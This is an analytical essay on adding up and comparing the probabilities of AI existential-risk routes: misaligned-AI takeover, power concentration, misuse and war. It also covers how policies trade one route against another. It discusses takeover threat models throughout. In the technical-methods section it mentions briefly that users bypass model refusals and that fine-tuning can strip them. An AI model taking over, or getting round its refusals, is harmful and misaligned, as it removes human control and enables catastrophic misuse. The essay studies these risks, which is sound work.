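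If someone fills in a list of routes with a default guess for each, a longer list will produce a higher total even if it describes the same dangers. Someone who divides misuse into biological and digital attacks has to divide the original probability between them too.

### Which catastrophe comes first

Only one route can be the first to end humanity's prospects, so the probabilities that each route comes first always add up to the total probability.

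To work them out, a forecaster needs some information about timing. If a takeover in the example always came before the other catastrophes, it would come first in 20% of futures, and one of the others would come first in 15.2%. If it always came after them, it would come first only in the 16.2% of futures where it happened and neither of the others did. If the risk of each catastrophe stayed constant throughout the period, takeover would come first in about 18.1% of futures and the other two in about 8.55% each.

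Someone who says "20% for takeover" could mean either kind of probability. If the 20%, 10% and 10% were each the probability that a particular route comes first, the total would be 40%.

Neither kind directly measures how much safety a government would gain by removing a route. If it could eliminate the risk of takeover and leave the other dangers unchanged, the remaining risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The total would fall by 16.2 points instead of 20, because in 3.8% of futures a coup, an attack or a war would also have been enough to end humanity's prospects. Medicine has the same problem with competing causes of death, since a cure for heart disease leaves more people alive to die of cancer. Preventing takeover might still give people decades before the other catastrophe arrived, but a figure for the whole period doesn't count that gain.

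### Where a percentage point is worth most

Because survival chances multiply, the value of reducing one risk depends on the others. In the example, cutting the standalone risk of takeover by one point lowers the total by 0.81 points, compared with 0.72 for the same cut to power concentration. Reducing the larger risk is therefore better if both cuts take the same effort.

The difference grows when the risks are severe. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths give the example of two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and one that it has a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%). In their experiment, people divided a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. On average they spread the money too evenly and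 gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

Under the career model, a person should divide the amount by which they could reduce each risk by the chance of surviving that risk, then choose the work with the highest result. If AI has a 90% chance of ending the world and biological risks have a 10% chance, the person would have to be nine times better at reducing biological risk than AI risk to justify working on it.

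A commenter on the experiment objected that real risks are much smaller than the ones in it, and that adding up the reductions is close enough if each risk is at most 10%. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, raising the lower one slightly does 10% more good than raising the higher one by the same amount. If the lower one is 80%, raising it does about 24% more good. The refinement therefore matters little with Ord's figures but a great deal with Critch's.

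Elga and his colleagues recommend showing decision makers complete budgets, each labelled with the reduction in overall risk it would bring, rather than showing them one measure at a time.

### When the routes depend on each other

The routes are unlikely to be independent, although assuming independence is convenient. Some conditions could make several routes more probable at once. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, so only a few parties may be able to afford them. It adds that military and economic competition tempts people to give the systems more control. Its writer worries that the "default path" may be a concentration of power, in a few organisations or in the AI itself.

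The more often the routes occur in the same futures, the lower the total. In the extreme case, every future with a coup, an attack or a war would also have a takeover, and the total would be only 20%. Preventing takeover might then not lower the total at all. If half of the takeover futures also had a successful coup and the other half a catastrophic attack or war, humanity would still be lost in all of them.

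Takeover and power concentration may also exclude each other. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a world in which a handful of companies each run a million copies of a few AI minds, so the values of one to ten minds direct almost everything. He added that nobody can currently choose those values, because the alignment problem is unsolved. A would-be dictator would therefore be relying on an AI that nobody knows how to control.

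*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes the same connection. People can carry out a long plan to dominate others with AI only if the AI is aligned well enough to pursue their goals. If it isn't, the danger is that it takes over. If takeover and power concentration never occur in the same future, together they cover 30% of futures, and the total including misuse and war is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%. If none of the routes overlapped, the total would be the full 40%.

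These calculations leave out the effect that a measure against one route can have on the probability of another. Suppose that AI is misaligned in 20% of futures, all of which end in takeover, and that plotters seize permanent power in one in eight of the rest, or 10% of all futures. If engineers learned to align every system, the plotters would have an obedient AI in every future. The probability of power concentration would rise to 12.5%, and the total would fall from 37% to about 21.3% instead of 19%. Solving alignment would still be well worth it, but the benefit would be smaller than one would estimate from the figures for the separate routes.

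Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off may be avoidable. Alignment comes in degrees, and a system could be aligned enough not to take over without being a perfect tool for its owner. An AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would also refuse to help one group dominate the rest. But they warn that partial alignment could barely reduce the chance of a takeover while making the system useful enough for a single catastrophic attack.

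### Policies that trade one route for another

Suppose a government brings all advanced AI development into one guarded project. No careless competitor can release a dangerous system, and the project has time to test its own. But the few people in charge now control the only advanced AI. Say that this halves takeover to 10% and doubles power concentration to 20%. The total is then

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 35.2%

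A government that published only the narrow count could truthfully announce that it had halved its doom figure, even though humanity would be no safer.

| Invented policy | Takeover | Power concentration | Misuse and war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 10% | 10% | 35.2% |
| Takeover abolished | 0% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Takeover halved, no side effects | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27.1% |
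| Tight central control | 10% | 20% | 10% | 35.2% |

The total stays the same only because of the numbers in the example. If the probability of takeover started at 60%, the same policy would halve it to 30% and the total would fall from 67.6% to 49.6%. If it started at 4%, the total would rise from 22.2% to 29.4%. Two people could therefore agree on all the policy's effects, including how much it helps a dictator, and still disagree about whether to adopt it because they start with different estimates of the probability of takeover.

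Dependence between the routes could also change the conclusion. If a project failed to align its AI, its leaders would gain less power than they expected, so some of the added coups would fail. But leaders eager to use the AI against their rivals might skip safety tests, and the risk of takeover would then fall by less than half.

The total also treats every existential catastrophe as equally bad. Someone may prefer a human dictator to a machine with alien goals, or either of them to extinction. The post *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* considers what individuals might do if they controlled artificial superintelligence (ASI), and notes that intuitions differ and careful analysis is scarce. Suppose someone thinks a permanent dictatorship would destroy half as much of humanity's potential as the other catastrophes. If the dangers stay constant over the period,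 central control lowers that person's expected loss from about 30.9% of humanity's potential to about 26.1%, even though the probability of catastrophe stays the same. Separate figures for each route let people apply their own weights, which a single percentage doesn't.

Technical work can involve a similar trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung looked at methods developers already use, including a common one in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers people prefer. This makes the model more helpful and honest, which also makes it a better source of dangerous information for a user who wants to cause harm. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but users have found many ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them.

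Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's behavior by inserting patterns into its internal activity. It can make a model more or less honest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" introduced a method in which a model gives the feedback instead of a person, and acknowledged that this also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

The effect depends on who has access. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it, but changing its internal activity requires access to the model itself, which only its developers have unless they publish it or someone steals it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They recommend making models harder to trick, controlling AI systems by means that don't depend on their goals, and above all better governance. Their conclusion is tentative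 and concerns AGI, which nobody had built when they wrote, so it can support a higher figure for misuse but not a specific one.

### Who needs which count

For people who think takeover is nearly certain, the other routes add little to the total. MIRI says its research scientists believe that smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. Raising takeover in the example to 95% gives a total of just under 96%, so power concentration, misuse and war together add less than one percentage point. A forum writer with a similar view thinks that anyone who builds a superintelligence is much more likely to die with everyone else than to gain a stranglehold on wealth and power. The writer would worry about the owner's intentions only if people somehow survived.

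This is a sound reason to work on takeover first, but it holds only while takeover stays so likely. If a breakthrough in alignment cut the 95% to 20%, the other two routes would add 15.2 points, and people who had ignored them might already have accepted dangerous concentrations of power.

The philosopher Will MacAskill treats the other dangers as comparable to takeover. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he gave 1% to 40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover, and said that on a podcast he had put the risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on the exact meaning. He described human coups and concentration of power as other "existential-level challenges" and wanted measures against takeover to avoid making them worse. He feared that Yudkowsky and Soares's book would lead people to centralise AI development so much that a takeover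 by humans became more likely. He expects humanity to mishandle the future even if alignment goes well.

If the other two routes are at 10% each, the total is about 20% when takeover is at 1% and about 51% when takeover is at 40%. Within the range MacAskill mentioned, the narrow count could therefore be anywhere from a twentieth of the total to more than three quarters of it. Someone that unsure about takeover can't judge the total danger from the narrow count alone.

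MacAskill favours pursuing many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI development at its most dangerous stage. One person replied that these "easier wins" would not keep anybody alive, because they were unlikely to bring the risk of takeover below 50%, and that only a pause could. The two disagree about the size of the takeover risk and about what can reduce it, so agreeing on which routes to count would not settle their dispute. The original post listed several questions that matter more to MIRI than whether the risk is 20%, 50% or higher, including whether a serious part of the risk comes from rogue AI and not just misuse.

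Alignment researchers need the narrow count to judge their own work. If a new training method halves the risk of takeover in the example and has no side effects, the total falls from 35.2% to 27.1%. But if an unrelated war scare raised the risk from misuse and war to 20% in the same year, the total would return to 35.2% and hide the method's success. The researchers still need separate figures for misuse and power concentration to find out whether the method has made either worse.

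People deciding whether to build advanced AI at all need the broad count, because not building it would remove every route that depends on it. In the example, a government that looked only at takeover would count a 20% risk and overlook another 15.2 percentage points. According to the post *Alignment is not all you need*, races to deploy unsafe systems, power concentration and people's loss of economic leverage would remain problems even if alignment were solved. The government would also have to consider the catastrophes that AI might prevent.

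Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives another reason to look beyond takeover. He thinks the fundamental danger is that superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not the AI goes rogue. He believes many people have mistakenly dismissed the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He also argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If so, the figure for takeover alone might fall while the total rises.

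The stakes may be large enough for even small additions to the total risk to matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much a planner acting for society should be willing to pay to avoid existential risk from AI. In some of its scenarios, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small risks. The results vary too much with assumptions about economic growth and how much the future matters to guide an actual budget. But the planner has the same reason to pay to avoid extinction whether a rogue AI or a terrorist would cause it.

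### Can one total guide action?

A commenter on the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett doubted that a total combining the risks of too much AI and too little could be useful. The commenter wrote that even if experts agreed humanity had only a 10% chance of getting AI right, nobody could tell from this whether to shut down AI research, give it more money, or do nothing because neither would help.

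The organisers agreed. They had meant to find out only what respondents thought would have gone wrong if there was a catastrophe, not which measures they favoured. They added that somebody else could ask about measures in a separate survey, and that another recent survey had covered them.

That is a fair defence of the survey, which also asked about separate scenarios. The objection still applies to anyone who uses a total to argue for a particular policy. A breakdown by route helps but isn't enough, because the route with the highest risk may be the hardest to change. If nothing could reduce a 20% risk of takeover, but a law that took little effort could halve a 10% risk of misuse, the law would be the better option. To choose between policies, people need to know how much each one would change the total.

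### Maps of doom

An early list, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, sets out many ways AI could go wrong and stresses that any one of them might be enough. It acknowledges that the items are not fully separate, since some are causes or subcategories of others, and suggests turning the list into a graph to show these connections.

*We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tree-shaped tool that a team led by Sean Herrington built at AI Safety Camp in 2026. The user chooses a danger, such as existential catastrophe, and a period. The first branch divides possible worlds into those where AI makes the danger more likely and those where it doesn't. The user then estimates the probability of each kind of world and the risk of catastrophe in it. If a user gives the first kind an 80% probability and a 20% risk, and the second a 20% probability and a 5% risk, the total risk is 16% + 1% = 17%. The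 two parts can be added because no world is on both branches.

Further branches cover whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several, whether the most dangerous AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing, and whether it expects that danger to occur. The tool then calculates how much the total would change if the user revised any one answer.

It can also compare two people. In the team's example, one person puts the risk in a world with several AIs at 10% and another puts it at 15%. Adopting the second person's answer would raise the first person's total by 2.2 percentage points, which implies that the first person gives such a world a 44% probability. Agreeing on one branch can also widen the gap between two totals. If a pessimist is more hopeful than an optimist about only that branch, adopting the optimist's answer there raises the pessimist's total further.

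Drawing the tree helped the team see that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI might cause a catastrophe by mistake, a possibility they had mostly overlooked. They compare such an AI to humans, who are clever enough to reach the Moon but have still changed their own planet's climate. Such a mistake is neither misuse nor a takeover, so someone working only from the usual list of routes could miss it.

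The team found it hard to define an AI-driven world and debated the question repeatedly. Their working idea is to ask whether AI raises or lowers the overall danger. Under this test, a natural plague unrelated to AI falls on the AI side if AI adds to the overall risk, and a rare takeover by misaligned AI falls on the other side if AI prevents more catastrophes than it causes. The user's figure for the AI branch is therefore not a broad count of catastrophes in which AI played a decisive part.

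The team also wanted a structure that people with very different views could all accept, which limited the questions they could include. One commenter thought it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has a model of the catastrophe. The team replied that "AI" also covers simple systems, such as a missile detector that a nuclear power has put in charge of retaliation, and that some parts of a shared tree will be meaningless to some users and essential to others. Commenters wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will agree to a ban. The basic tree also has no question about human intent, so a superintelligence that knowingly kills everyone on a terrorist's orders could be placed on the same branch as one that does so for its own ends.

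Adding more questions would also create problems. Carlsmith notes that splitting an argument into many conditional steps may bias the result, while compressing it into a few can hide how many things must all be true. The tool lets people enter ranges instead of exact numbers to show how unsure they are of each answer, but ranges can't reveal a missing branch. It also includes ready-made trees for well-known people. An AI produced these from their public statements, and none of them has endorsed the trees, so nobody should quote them as anyone's real P(doom).

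Another participant in the project decided that work on the trees had stalled over definitions. The group kept having to ask what counts as a goal, or whether an AI that is merely indifferent to people is misaligned, and putting a probability on such a question doesn't forecast anything. The participant built a separate tool that starts with the conditions that make a society vulnerable. It multiplies the chance that those conditions can be changed, the chance that AI is capable of changing them, and the chance that they then worsen faster than people can correct them. The result doesn't depend on whether the harm comes from a rogue superintelligence, a misused system or thousands of interacting bots. This avoids the arguments over classification, but an alignment researcher couldn't use the result to estimate how much of the danger better alignment would remove.
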